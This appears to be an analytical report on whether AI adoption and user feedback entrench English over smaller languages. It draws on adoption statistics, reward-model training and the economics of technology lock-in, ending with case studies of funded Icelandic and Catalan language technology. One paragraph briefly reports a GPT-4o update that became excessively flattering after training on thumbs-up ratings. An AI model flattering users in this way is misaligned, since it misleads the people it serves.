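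A chatbot's opening message and people's expectations of it can also affect which language they use. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied students in Curaçao and Aruba who use four languages in daily life. The researchers expected frequent switching between languages, but the chatbot had to open in English, and people tend to reply in the language their partner uses. The students may also have assumed that the chatbot would be bad at Papiamentu, the local creole. People who avoid a language because they expect a model to handle it badly may keep avoiding it for some time after the model improves.

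A rich English-speaking country can also have many users who write in other languages. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 65 languages in a sample of ChatGPT conversations from Australia, and only 60.7% of the conversations were in English. The sample comes from WildChat, which collects chats from an interface built for research, so its users may not be typical. But Misra and colleagues' method, which classes Australia as English-speaking, misses a lot of use in other languages.

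### Did better Korean and Japanese bring more users?

Microsoft makes the strongest claim that quality brings users. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) says better support for local languages "appears to be" a key driver of growth in AI use in Asia, led by South Korea, Thailand and Japan. The next table gives the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The latest figures come from news reports on Microsoft's data by the Thai agency InfoQuest (2026) and the Chinese technology site IT Home (*微软报告*, 2026).

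| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North (mostly rich countries) | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South (mostly poorer countries) | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Gap in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

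The gap in AI use between North and South keeps widening in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed. Microsoft attributes the South's lag mainly to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. It reports that 70.1% of people in the North and 48.2% in the South have basic digital skills. If all AI users have these skills, about 39% of people with them in the North and 32% in the South used AI in early 2026. Most of the gap would then reflect digital skills rather than language, unless language also helps explain why people lack those skills.

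South Korea provides the strongest evidence that better AI performance in a language increases use. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. AI use in the country rose by almost five percentage points in the second half of that year. But Microsoft lists two other causes. The government was promoting AI in schools and public services, and a craze in April 2025 for ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli attracted millions of first-time users. All three happened within a few months of each other, so the national totals can't show how much each contributed.

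The gap between Japanese and English closed on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o scored 69% in Japanese and 75% in English, and GPT-5 scored 87% and 85%. In the first quarter of 2026, AI use in Japan rose by 3.4 points, a little over twice the global rise of 1.5 points reported by Microsoft, although Microsoft describes Japan's rise as more than three times as fast as the global average.

The United States is a rough comparison, because English speakers had good models all along. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, AI use grew by 19% there, 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. Models' better Korean, Thai and Japanese could explain some of the extra growth. But use also grew by about 26% in El Salvador and 25% in Russia, even though models had been good at Spanish and Russian for years. Price also matters. People in Africa use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek at two to four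 times the rate of people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this partly to DeepSeek being free and partly to promotion by companies such as Huawei.

None of the three leading languages is low-resource, so Laos is a more relevant case. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* lists it among the countries where people use AI less than income and internet access would predict. By early 2026, use in Laos had grown by 31% from its low starting point. That could mean models had improved in Lao, or that their weakness in Lao had never been much of an obstacle.

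### How conversations enter training

Developers can train a later model on what people write in conversations, after removing personal details. They can also look for corrections, such as a user rephrasing a question after a bad answer, and train the model to give the better answer first. Or they can use the records to find where the model does poorly, then pay people to write examples and tests for those areas. The terms of most consumer chatbots allow training on conversations unless the user opts out, while companies usually exclude business customers' data by default.

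Ratings take a more indirect route. Developers use them to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well. In the standard method, the scores have to match the choices people made between pairs of replies:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If a reward model scores one reply a point higher than another, people should prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on few Swahili ratings scores Swahili replies mostly by what it learned from other languages, so it may give a high score to good advice written in clumsy Swahili.

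Ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. If speakers of one language press thumbs-down more readily than other users, and the developer doesn't correct for it, training could also make the model less likely to answer in that language.

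Many people also rate text they can't judge. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* notes that users have difficulty assessing text in a language they don't know. For example, an English speaker who knows no Wolof may give a thumbs-up to a nonsensical Wolof translation.

Developers don't receive data from all use of their models. Anyone can download the Chichewa chatbot and run it on their own computer, and Microsoft then gets none of the conversations. Such use can help improve the next model only if a local organisation collects the data itself, as Jacaranda Health did with questions about pregnancy in Kenya. This matters more for small languages because so many of them depend on adapted open models.

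### How much users could add

Conversations could be a large source of text for a language that has little of it. Suppose 100,000 people, about one Swahili speaker in 800, each write three 60-token messages a week in Swahili. In a year they would write about 940 million tokens, more than the 770 million tokens of Swahili in MADLAD-400, the web dataset used in the transfer experiments. If 100 million people did the same in English, they would add only a third to the English in that dataset.

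The useful amount would be much smaller, because people ask the same things over and over and some refuse to share their data. A model also learns little new Swahili from the replies, because a model wrote them. If nine in ten people who would prefer Swahili switch or give up, as in the earlier example, 94 million tokens are left, and those who switch write their messages in English instead.

Use in a language may speed up a model's improvement in that language, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. In mathematics and programming, software can check answers, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without asking anyone to rate them. Some of that skill carries over to other languages, which may be one reason Anthropic's Yoruba scores rose so much. Yoruba conversations are an unlikely explanation because African languages were almost absent from Copilot in 2024. However, people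 may use Claude differently, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's use by language.

A developer could measure how much users' conversations in a language such as Swahili improve a model by training two versions, one with those conversations and one without. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, outsiders can only guess at the size of the effect.

### Does the improvement stay in one language?

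If a Swahili speaker corrects a wrong date, the model can use the right date in any language, but correcting an unnatural phrase helps only Swahili. Many English conversations teach a model to follow instructions or admit uncertainty, and these behaviors can carry over to other languages. The Chichewa chatbot got much of its ability to hold a conversation from Google's chat version of Gemma, whose training had little to do with Chichewa. The more improvements carry over, the less English speakers' use of AI adds to English's lead.

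Even improvements that stay in one language don't necessarily produce runaway growth. Suppose that, for a given language:

- 1% better quality brings a% more use,
- 1% more use brings b% more useful data, and
- 1% more data brings c% better quality.

One trip round the cycle then multiplies an improvement by g = a × b × c. If g is below 1, the total improvement is approximately

total = first improvement × (1 + g + g² + ...) = first improvement / (1 − g)

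With a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, g is 0.1, and a 10% improvement eventually levels off at about 11%. The lead grows without limit only if g is 1 or more.

The constants that Longpre and colleagues fitted in their multilingual experiments imply that 1% more text reduces the loss due to a shortage of text by about 0.15%, which roughly indicates the size of c. If that is a fair measure of quality, a 1% improvement would have to bring nearly 7% more useful data for the cycle to accelerate. That seems unlikely for English, whose speakers already use chatbots in their own language. It is more plausible for a language in which chatbots are almost good enough for speakers to stop switching to English, because a small improvement might then lead many of them to use their own language. After that, further improvements would attract fewer people.

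### When bad output becomes training text

Using AI in a language that models handle badly can make the supply of text in that language worse. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes well-meaning people who try to help small languages by publishing machine-translated text. Many of them can't tell whether the translations are correct. The errors stay online, and developers later collect them as training data.

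Machine translation on Wikipedia is a serious risk for many small languages, because they have little web text beyond a Wikipedia edition and a Bible. If a language has two million words online and volunteers add a million words of unchecked machine translation to its Wikipedia, a third of its online text is then machine-made. In English, the same million words would be less than a millionth of the total. A language detector may not catch badly translated pages, because they can still look like the right language.

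More use then brings worse data, so b in the formula is negative. This could widen the gap between languages even if no company changed its investments, because people using AI to write add mostly fluent text to the web in English but add mistakes in poorly supported languages. Global Voices gives no measure of how much this has harmed any model, and better translation software should reduce the number of new mistakes.

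Machine-generated text isn't always harmful. The mixture used to train the Chichewa model included machine translations and worked better than raw web text alone. But the team knew which part was translated and could limit its share. A developer who collects a small Wikipedia edition usually doesn't know which articles a fluent speaker wrote, and may have nobody on staff who could tell.

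## Do technology markets usually settle on one winner?

Feedback could give English a growing lead without leaving other languages with nothing. In a winner-takes-all market, one competitor ends up with nearly everything, but many markets with strong feedback have kept several competitors for decades. Economists have studied why these outcomes differ, mostly in typewriters, railways and software. The conditions they identified for a single winner apply fairly directly to AI companies, but need some changes to apply to languages.

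### When a lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined people choosing between two new technologies, A and B. He published the finished model in 1989. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose a technology and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For example, each person might get 20 points for choosing the technology they prefer or 10 for choosing the other, plus one point for every person who has already made the same choice.

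| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers A | 20 + users of A | 10 + users of B |
| Someone who prefers B | 10 + users of A | 20 + users of B |

At first people follow their tastes, so the lead goes up and down as in a coin-tossing game. But if A gets 11 users ahead, those extra users are worth 11 points, and even someone who prefers B does better with A. That person's choice increases A's lead, so everyone who comes later chooses A too. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general condition. A has won for good once

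A's lead > (how much B's fans prefer B) / (value added by each user)

which is 10 / 1 here. Starting from zero, one side gets 11 ahead after 121 people on average. If A happens to be 5 ahead at some point, its chance of winning is 16 in 22, or about 73%.

Luck matters much less if tastes are uneven. If 55% of people prefer A, it wins about 90% of the time, and if 60% do, it wins about 99% of the time. English had a much larger advantage in potential customers than this when language models took off, so the adoption model is no reason to think its lead was an accident.

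The result depends on increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes a technology more attractive. With constant returns, existing users don't affect a technology's appeal, so everyone follows their own taste. After 10,000 people have chosen, a typical lead is about 100 users, or a split of 50.5% to 49.5%. With diminishing returns, each user makes the technology less attractive, as with hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first. If each user subtracts a point from a technology's appeal, everyone chooses the technology that is behind once the lead exceeds 10 users, so the market stays almost evenly split.

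Increasing returns don't guarantee a single winner. Suppose a technology gains one point of value for each of its first eight users and nothing after that. Its advantage can't exceed 8 points, which isn't enough to win over users with a 10-point preference for its rival, so both technologies survive. Arthur also describes two kinds of cotton-spinning machine that shared the market until the 1920s. One was more efficient, but the other could spin a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

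### Network effects and what weakens them

One source of increasing returns is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) distinguish direct effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as when a popular computer attracts more software. They also mention repair services, which are easier to find for a popular make of car.

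In their model, what a customer gains from a purchase is

basic value + value of the expected network − price

Customers have to guess how many others will buy, and their guesses can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and the keenest customer would pay $100 for it even if nobody else had it. The next customer would pay $99, and so on down. If everyone expects one company to dominate, and its network is worth $120 to each customer, its most profitable price is $110, at which 110 customers buy. The keenest customer gains 100 + 120 − 110 = $110. She would gain only $100 from a rival with no network, even if its product were free, so the rival would have to pay her at least $10 to switch.

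If the network is worth only $60, the leader has 80 customers at a price of $80, and the keenest customer gains $80. A rival can win her with any price below $20. So in this model one company can hold the whole market only if its network is worth at least as much as the product alone is worth to the keenest customer. A telephone easily meets that condition because it is useless if nobody else has one, whereas a chatbot is useful even if nobody else has it.

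Katz and Shapiro also found that several companies can survive if their products work together. Customers then all belong to one network, whichever company they buy from, so a large company loses the advantage of its size. Companies with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit customers overall, while companies with small networks tend to favour it.

A track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting railways use it, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) describes how incompatible gauges nevertheless persisted in the United States. A split between standards does the most harm when network effects are strong, users want similar things, and earlier investments make it hard to build converters, use both standards or switch together. The southern American railways did eventually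 switch together in 1886, moving thousands of miles of track to almost the northern gauge in about two days.

When some people use two competing products, which economists call multihoming, others can use just one and still reach them. IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition part 2* (2020) explains how this weakens the tendency towards a single winner. If most shops accept both Visa and Mastercard, for example, a shopper needs only one card, and neither company can use the shops to drive out the other.

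Differences in taste have to be large to keep a market from settling on one platform. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) describes experiments in which groups of four or eight players repeatedly chose between two platforms. The researchers designed half of the markets to keep both platforms, but nearly all settled on one, even when the two were identical. Both survived only when each suited a different type of player and that fit mattered substantially more than any difference in quality. Eight people in a laboratory can coordinate more easily than millions of customers, so real markets probably settle on one platform less readily. The online dating market hadn't done so in 2012, when the largest site had less than 20% of the market and smaller ones served particular groups.

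### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the inventor of an early typewriter rearranged the letters to stop its metal bars from jamming. At the beginning of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other companies soon sold typewriters that didn't jam this way. Some used a layout called Ideal, whose main row had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, these companies began to offer QWERTY as well.

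David's explanation is that typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Businesses therefore wanted QWERTY machines, and new typists wanted to learn QWERTY because businesses used it. Changing the machines was getting cheaper, but retraining typists was still expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David considered QWERTY "the wrong system" because a layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932 was supposed to be much faster. He cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

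*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) accepts that QWERTY won but argues that it is about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 summary of the evidence in Reason, describes a Navy study in which 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak keyboards, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists who retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the first and last tests for Dvorak, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for QWERTY, which hid much of the QWERTY group's early improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment.

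A better-controlled study for the US government in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak keyboards needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports from 1888 and 1889 of typing contests in which users of rival keyboards did very well, so QWERTY had faced real competition.

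Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, defends David with figures that Liebowitz and Margolis cite. Three studies found Dvorak faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis see no clear advantage in these results, but Kay points out that even a small advantage should win customers in ordinary competition unless something prevents it. Kay also concludes that in 1873 QWERTY was close to the best available solution to jamming, a problem later typewriters no longer had.

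The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If Dvorak is 5% faster and takes 100 hours to learn, an experienced typist must work about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time typing, before the time saved makes up for the training. Few employers would pay for that training when the typist might leave, so an advantage of this size could easily fail to displace QWERTY. An advantage that made up for the training in ten days would almost certainly have displaced it. The case is therefore evidence, at most, that a market can lock in a slightly worse product.

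Experiments also suggest that people rarely stay with a clearly worse product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for such cases in the laboratory and found none. They concluded that the danger was "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Hossain and Morgan also worked on the platform experiments, where nearly every market settled on one winner, so a market can easily settle on one product without ending up with a worse one.

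Manufacturers changed the machines because retraining people cost more, which is the part of this story most relevant to languages. A new language takes far longer to learn than a new keyboard. If a language's speakers have enough money to be worth serving, it should usually be cheaper for companies to adapt AI to the language than for the speakers to switch to another. If they don't, the speakers have to learn another language or do without the AI.

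### Web search

Web search looks much more like a winner-takes-all market. Google had 92% of searches worldwide in 2023, according to figures in Allcott, Castillo and colleagues' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2024). The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Google's victory over Yahoo and AltaVista as an example of increasing returns, but those two companies were well established before Google started. Their lead didn't protect them because anyone could try a new search engine by typing in a different address.

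Google's lead could be harder to overturn if its users' searches improve its results. Search engines use data on which links people click to improve their results, much as a chatbot developer might use conversations. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* by keeping a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varying only the amount of data it used. More data on rare queries improved its results. The small engine was already about as good as Google for some types of query. Rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, explained the overall difference in quality.

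Even a small search company has received common queries such as "weather tomorrow" many times. It may have received a question about an unusual disease only once, while Google has received it thousands of times. Data from users should therefore matter most in languages that few people search in, such as Wolof, where almost every query is rare. But it may matter less for questions that are common in other languages, because the search engine may be able to translate them and use its data from those languages.

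Better results don't necessarily bring more users. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with Google and Microsoft's Bing. Asking people to choose a search engine hardly increased Bing's share, but many Google users who were paid to try Bing had a higher opinion of it afterwards and preferred to keep it. ProMarket reports that 40% of those told to use Bing temporarily stayed with it, and 44% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back.

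Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would double if people knew its quality, paid attention and could switch without effort. If that held worldwide, Bing would still be far behind, because all of Google's rivals together had 8% of searches. In an earlier version of their paper, they used Microsoft's search records to estimate what would happen if Google shared its data, and found that the effect on market shares might be small. This is compatible with the experiment by Klein and colleagues, who think data sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. More data improves search results, but people who never think about their search engine won't notice the improvement.

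Despite its worldwide share, Google also doesn't lead in every country. Baidu leads in China and Yandex in Russia, and in South Korea Naver has long been Google's main rival and has often been ahead. Baidu owes much of its position to the Chinese state. Google closed its mainland search service in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and China now blocks Google. In Russia, Google agreed in 2017 to let Android users choose their search engine, and Yandex gained users. A choice screen evidently helps more when people already know and like the alternative.

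Naver, a South Korean search engine, is the most relevant example for language. When it started, there was little Korean text on the web. In 2002 it launched a service where people answered each other's questions in Korean, which gave it pages that Google didn't have. A shortage of text in a language can therefore protect a local company that finds a way to get more of it written. But Korean has about 80 million speakers, and South Korea is rich and well connected. A company trying the same in Wolof would have fewer people to write answers and less advertising revenue to pay for the service.

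### The languages of the web

English had a large early lead on the web, but its share of pages fell from 75% in 1998 to 45% in 2005, according to estimates by Daniel Pimienta, Daniel Prado and Álvaro Blanco in a 2009 UNESCO report. For every page in English, there were about 0.33 pages in other languages in 1998 and about 1.2 in 2005, a 3.7-fold increase.

After 2005 the estimate stayed at 45% until the study ended in 2008. The researchers didn't believe that the decline had stopped. They counted pages using search engines, which they thought had begun to favour English pages when indexing. Other methods have different biases. The company W3Techs, whose figures people quote most often, looks at heavily visited sites and usually identifies the language from the home page alone, so a site with an English home page and thousands of pages in Hindi can count as English. Estimates for the whole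 web have ranged from 20% to 50%.

These methods aren't comparable, so the figures of 45% in 2005 and nearly half today don't show a recovery. Within the W3Techs series, English's share fell from 55.5% in May 2023 to 49.3% in December 2025. Four other large languages, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, together gained 5.7 points, nearly as much as the 6.2 points English lost. The ten languages that led in December 2025 had about 85% of sites on both dates, while thousands of languages had less than 0.1% each.

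So English, the early leader, lost share while the top ten changed little. Dutch and Polish replaced Turkish and Persian between 2023 and 2025, but the other eight languages stayed. English led early mainly because Americans came online first. When Germans and Brazilians followed, they had readers in their own languages and companies that wanted to sell to them. Far fewer Chichewa speakers have come online, and few companies want to sell to them. AI development could follow the same course, with Portuguese or Korean gaining on English while the smallest languages stay where they are.

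### AI companies in late 2026

Competition between AI companies is still open. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models among the best, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. OpenAI had a large head start in users when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its rivals matched its models within a few years. This suggests that conversations with users don't give a company a decisive advantage.

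Using several models at once is easy. A person can ask two chatbots the same question, and a company that buys AI by the token can send simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. To change supplier, the company mostly has to adjust some code and test again. Switching is harder for someone whose chatbot has stored months of personal details, or for a business that bought its chatbot as part of its office software. The Bing experiment suggests that such defaults could matter a good deal, because many people never reconsider them.

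The market's concentration is hard to measure because companies publish different kinds of figures. The leading company can differ depending on whether one compares weekly users, monthly users or revenue, and people who use two chatbots count twice. Download records cover only open models. Among those models, Longpre and colleagues found that the early leaders had lost much of their share.

The cost of training a leading model is probably the strongest pressure towards fewer companies. A company has to pay it before earning anything, so there may be room for only a handful even if customers can switch freely. Unlike with a network effect, other developers can get much of the benefit if the model is open, as the Chichewa team did with Google's Gemma.

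### A winning company is not a winning language

A market can be concentrated among companies but not among languages, or the reverse. Google dominates search and offers it in more than a hundred languages. If one company took over the whole chatbot market, it might still serve Yoruba well, because a single multilingual model can spread its training cost over many languages. But ten equally strong companies could all compete for English speakers and ignore everyone else. Applying Arthur's model to languages therefore means treating the languages themselves as the competing options, with English as A and, for example, Swahili as B.

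A Dutch engineer who reads English easily may prefer Dutch by 2 points, so slightly better quality in English is enough for them to choose it. Someone who knows only Swahili prefers it by far more than 10 points and will not choose English, however much better the quality, until they learn it.

Over a longer period, people can learn another language, and this decision has a network effect too. In the model in *Bilingualism and Network Externalities* (Church and King, 1993), the benefit of learning a language grows with the number of people who speak it, and people may not make the choice that is best for everyone. Suppose 60 million people in a country speak one language and 40 million speak another, and being able to talk to a million more people is worth one point.

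| | Speaker of the smaller language | Speaker of the larger language |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from learning the other language | 60 points | 40 points |
| Learns it if the cost is 50 points | Yes | No |
| Learns it if the cost is 70 points | No | No |

At a cost of 50 points, only speakers of the smaller language learn the other one. At a cost of 70, nobody learns, even though it would be worthwhile overall. A speaker of the smaller language who learned the larger one would gain 60 points, and the 60 million people who could now talk to that person would together gain another 60. The total benefit of 120 exceeds the cost of 70, but the learner bears the whole cost and gets only half the benefit.

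People who learn a larger language usually keep their first one, which makes bilingualism a form of multihoming, the use of several competing platforms at once. A Kenyan student can ask about homework in English and write to family in Swahili. One language can therefore dominate some uses without dominating others. Programmers and scientists largely use English for their work, but families speak many different languages at home and have little reason to adopt a single one. AI in Swahili can keep its users for tasks such as writing to family even if English dominates technical work.

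Bilingual users can also increase the supply of content in their first language. In *Language, Internet and Platform Competition*, Jeon, Jullien and Klimenko (2018) studied a small country where a foreign platform competes with a domestic one. Bilingual people gather on the foreign platform for its English content, and creators who work in the home language then make more for the large audience there, as with Dutch videos on YouTube. The drawback is that the platforms compete less with each other. This result contradicts the worry that bilingual people abandon their own language online, but it depends on creators following the audience.

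### Translation as a converter

Translation connects language groups much as an adapter connects a plug to a different socket. Suppose software gives people 80% of the benefit of knowing the other language. In the example above, a speaker of the smaller language would gain only 12 more points by learning the larger one, which doesn't make up for the 50 points lost in learning it. People can then keep using their own language without losing contact with the larger group. A multilingual model goes further than ordinary translation because it can learn a fact from English text and explain it directly in Hindi.

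In Katz and Shapiro's model, a large company might protect its advantage by refusing to make a converter. Unlike a company's standard, English has no owner who could block translation in this way. Google, Meta and others have built translation into many products because it brings them more users, and anyone can build on the open versions.

But translation works worst where it would help most, because it needs text in both languages. It is excellent between English and French, but when a chatbot was less accurate in Inuktitut, translating with Microsoft's system recovered only part of the loss. Good translation can also reduce direct work on a language. If questions in Yoruba are translated for an English-speaking model and most answers are acceptable, a company has less reason to pay for Yoruba text or a better tokeniser. Yoruba speakers would then get a better service even though the number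 of Yoruba models stayed low.

### Which conditions hold

| What favours a single winner | AI companies | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of size keep growing | Partly. Training costs favour large companies, but rivals caught up with an early leader | Partly. More text helps, but each addition helps less, and other languages share some of the benefit |
| People use only one | No. Many can use several chatbots | No for bilingual people. Others are tied to their own language, which protects it |
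| Everyone wants much the same thing | Largely, for general chatbots | No. An answer in the wrong language can be worthless |
| Switching is expensive | Sometimes, because of defaults and stored history | Yes, but this protects every language that people already speak |
| There is no converter | No. Most models accept the same plain text | No for large languages. Often yes for small ones |

English mostly doesn't meet the conditions for taking nearly everything. Its advantage in text has diminishing returns, as experiments by Longpre and colleagues showed, and hundreds of millions of people can't use it. The conditions for a small group of languages to lead are much easier to meet. A language needs enough speakers with enough money to cover the fixed cost of serving it, and once it has them, it can keep its place beside English. "A few take most" therefore describes the web better than "winner-takes-all",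 since English has about half of the leading sites and nine other languages have most of the rest.

Open AI development is more lopsided than the web. In the Hugging Face count from September 2025, about 71% of the text models with a language label listed only English. That is closer to one winner, but it measures where developers put their effort. The quality of the best models is spread far more evenly, and Claude's exam scores in Yoruba are within a few points of its scores in English. Neither pattern describes the languages outside the leading group. A language whose speakers can't bring in enough revenue to cover the fixed cost of development gets very little whether English has 50% of the market or 90%. A fall in English's share helps such a language only if some of the effort moves to languages that companies have had no reason to serve.

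## Has deliberate funding changed a language's position?

If a few languages have locked in their lead, a government that spends a modest sum on another language should see little improvement, or an improvement that fades when the money stops. If the main obstacle is a one-time cost, such as collecting text, the improvement should last. A language could also need steady spending to keep its position, because the leading languages keep improving. The best-documented cases are European, and Icelandic is the clearest.

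### Icelandic

In 2012, the European research network META-NET sorted 30 languages into five groups by how well software supported them. For machine translation, Icelandic, Basque, Galician and Irish were in the bottom group (Pedersen, 2012), and Catalan was one group higher. Danish and Finnish were also in the bottom group, so even the official language of a rich state could have poor software support.

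Iceland's government decided in 2017 to fund a five-year language technology programme. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019-2023* (2020) puts the budget at around €14 million, or about €40 for each of the 350,000 native speakers. Work began in 2019 on text collections, speech software, translation and grammar checking, and most of the results are free for anyone to use. *Language Report Icelandic* (Rögnvaldsson, 2023) lists a text collection of almost 2.7 billion tokens and about 4,100 hours of recorded speech from 28,000 people, equal to 8% of the native speakers. Rögnvaldsson thinks the programme "revolutionised the situation", but still considers Icelandic low-resourced compared with most official European languages.

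The president and the culture minister also led a delegation to Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to offer them everything the programme had made. According to the Government of Iceland's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), OpenAI added a specially selected Icelandic dataset to GPT-4. The next table gives scores out of 100 from the *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* by Miðeind, an Icelandic company that worked with OpenAI on Icelandic.

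| Model | Common sense (guessing gives 50) | Inflecting words | Icelandic culture and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 39 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 | 77 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 88 | 38 |

GPT-5 later scored 94, 95 and 46. The improvement is large, but it can't all be attributed to the programme, because GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at nearly everything. As a rough comparison, *Latxa* (2024) introduced a family of Basque models that did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and worse than GPT-4 Turbo on most Basque tests, so OpenAI's models had improved a good deal in Basque too. Claude's Yoruba scores also rose steeply, although Yoruba has had no national programme like Iceland's.

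### What the Icelandic money left behind

The text that Iceland collected is still useful to people who build new models. In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026) trained encoders, which are models that analyse text rather than write it, on 9 billion tokens of open Icelandic text. Occhini and colleagues would count each encoder as one more Icelandic model, but Einarsson also measured the encoders' quality. The largest encoder trained from scratch did significantly better on all eleven tasks than IceBERT, which was trained on 2.7 billion tokens and has been the standard Icelandic encoder since 2022.

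Much of the new text came from the web, where different collections often contain the same pages. The Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, which Rögnvaldsson describes, was one of the two sources that supplied most of the text found in no other collection.

Language-specific work also improved how well models handled Icelandic. A multilingual encoder trained on more than 1,800 languages, including Icelandic, scored 50.1 at judging whether Icelandic sentences were acceptable, while IceBERT scored 73.6. On this scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. After Einarsson gave the multilingual model an Icelandic vocabulary and trained it on 11 billion more Icelandic tokens, counting repeats, it was not significantly worse than IceBERT on any task.

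Training the largest model took a little over eight hours on 16 machines with four top-end chips each, or 540 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,600, not counting salaries or trial runs. So once somebody has paid for the text, another developer can train a model on it very cheaply. Starting from an English model also reduced the amount of Icelandic text needed. On four tasks, the largest model that started this way was not significantly worse than one trained from scratch on eight times as much Icelandic.

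It is harder to tell whether the gains would survive an end to funding, because funding hasn't ended. The plan for 2024 to 2026 sets aside 40 million krónur a year for maintenance, roughly €280,000, or 2% of the first programme's whole budget. New projects, grants to companies and management bring the proposed total to at least 285 million krónur a year (about €2 million), around 70% of the first programme's yearly average. Maintaining the existing tools is cheap, but Iceland doesn't expect that to be enough, and its language policy describes the work as "never-ending".

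The programme may have helped to attract other money. Miðeind reports that it and the University of Iceland share about a fifth of a €7 million European grant for a model of the Germanic languages. Microsoft later gave about 6 million krónur, according to the University of Iceland's *Microsoft funds Icelandic language technology project*. This slightly resembles the supposed cycle, in which early work attracts investment, but the cycle requires revenue from users and these are grants.

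Icelandic text can also help improve models for a smaller, related language. *Family Matters* (2025) compared starting points for small models of Faroese, the language of the Faroe Islands. Starting from Icelandic rather than English alone gave better results in 17 of 20 comparisons on grammar, but in only 11 of 20 on comprehension.

### Catalan, Basque and Galician

Catalonia's government funded a similar project, AINA, with a budget of €13.5 million for 2020 to 2024, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Neix ‘AINA’, el projecte del Govern*. Catalan has about 10 million speakers, so this comes to €1.35 per speaker, compared with €40 in Iceland. The two totals are nearly equal despite the difference in population, as you would expect if the cost of basic resources is mostly fixed, though both budgets also reflect what politicians were willing to approve.

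AINA produced a collection of more than 17.4 billion words. Ara's *European AI will not speak Catalan* argues that this is more than enough for the EU's translation service, but the service leaves Catalan out because it isn't an official EU language. Funding ended the shortage of text but couldn't make Catalan official, which is good evidence that official status has an effect separate from the amount of text.

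Catalan has also received funding. The centre later announced €12 million over four years to continue AINA until 2026 (*El BSC rebrà 12 milions de la Generalitat*), although the two budget periods overlap, so some of the money may be counted twice. Diari Catalunya's *Record budget for Catalan* puts Catalonia's language-policy budget for 2026 at €126 million, more than double that of 2023. Most language policy has nothing to do with AI, so this figure doesn't measure AI spending.

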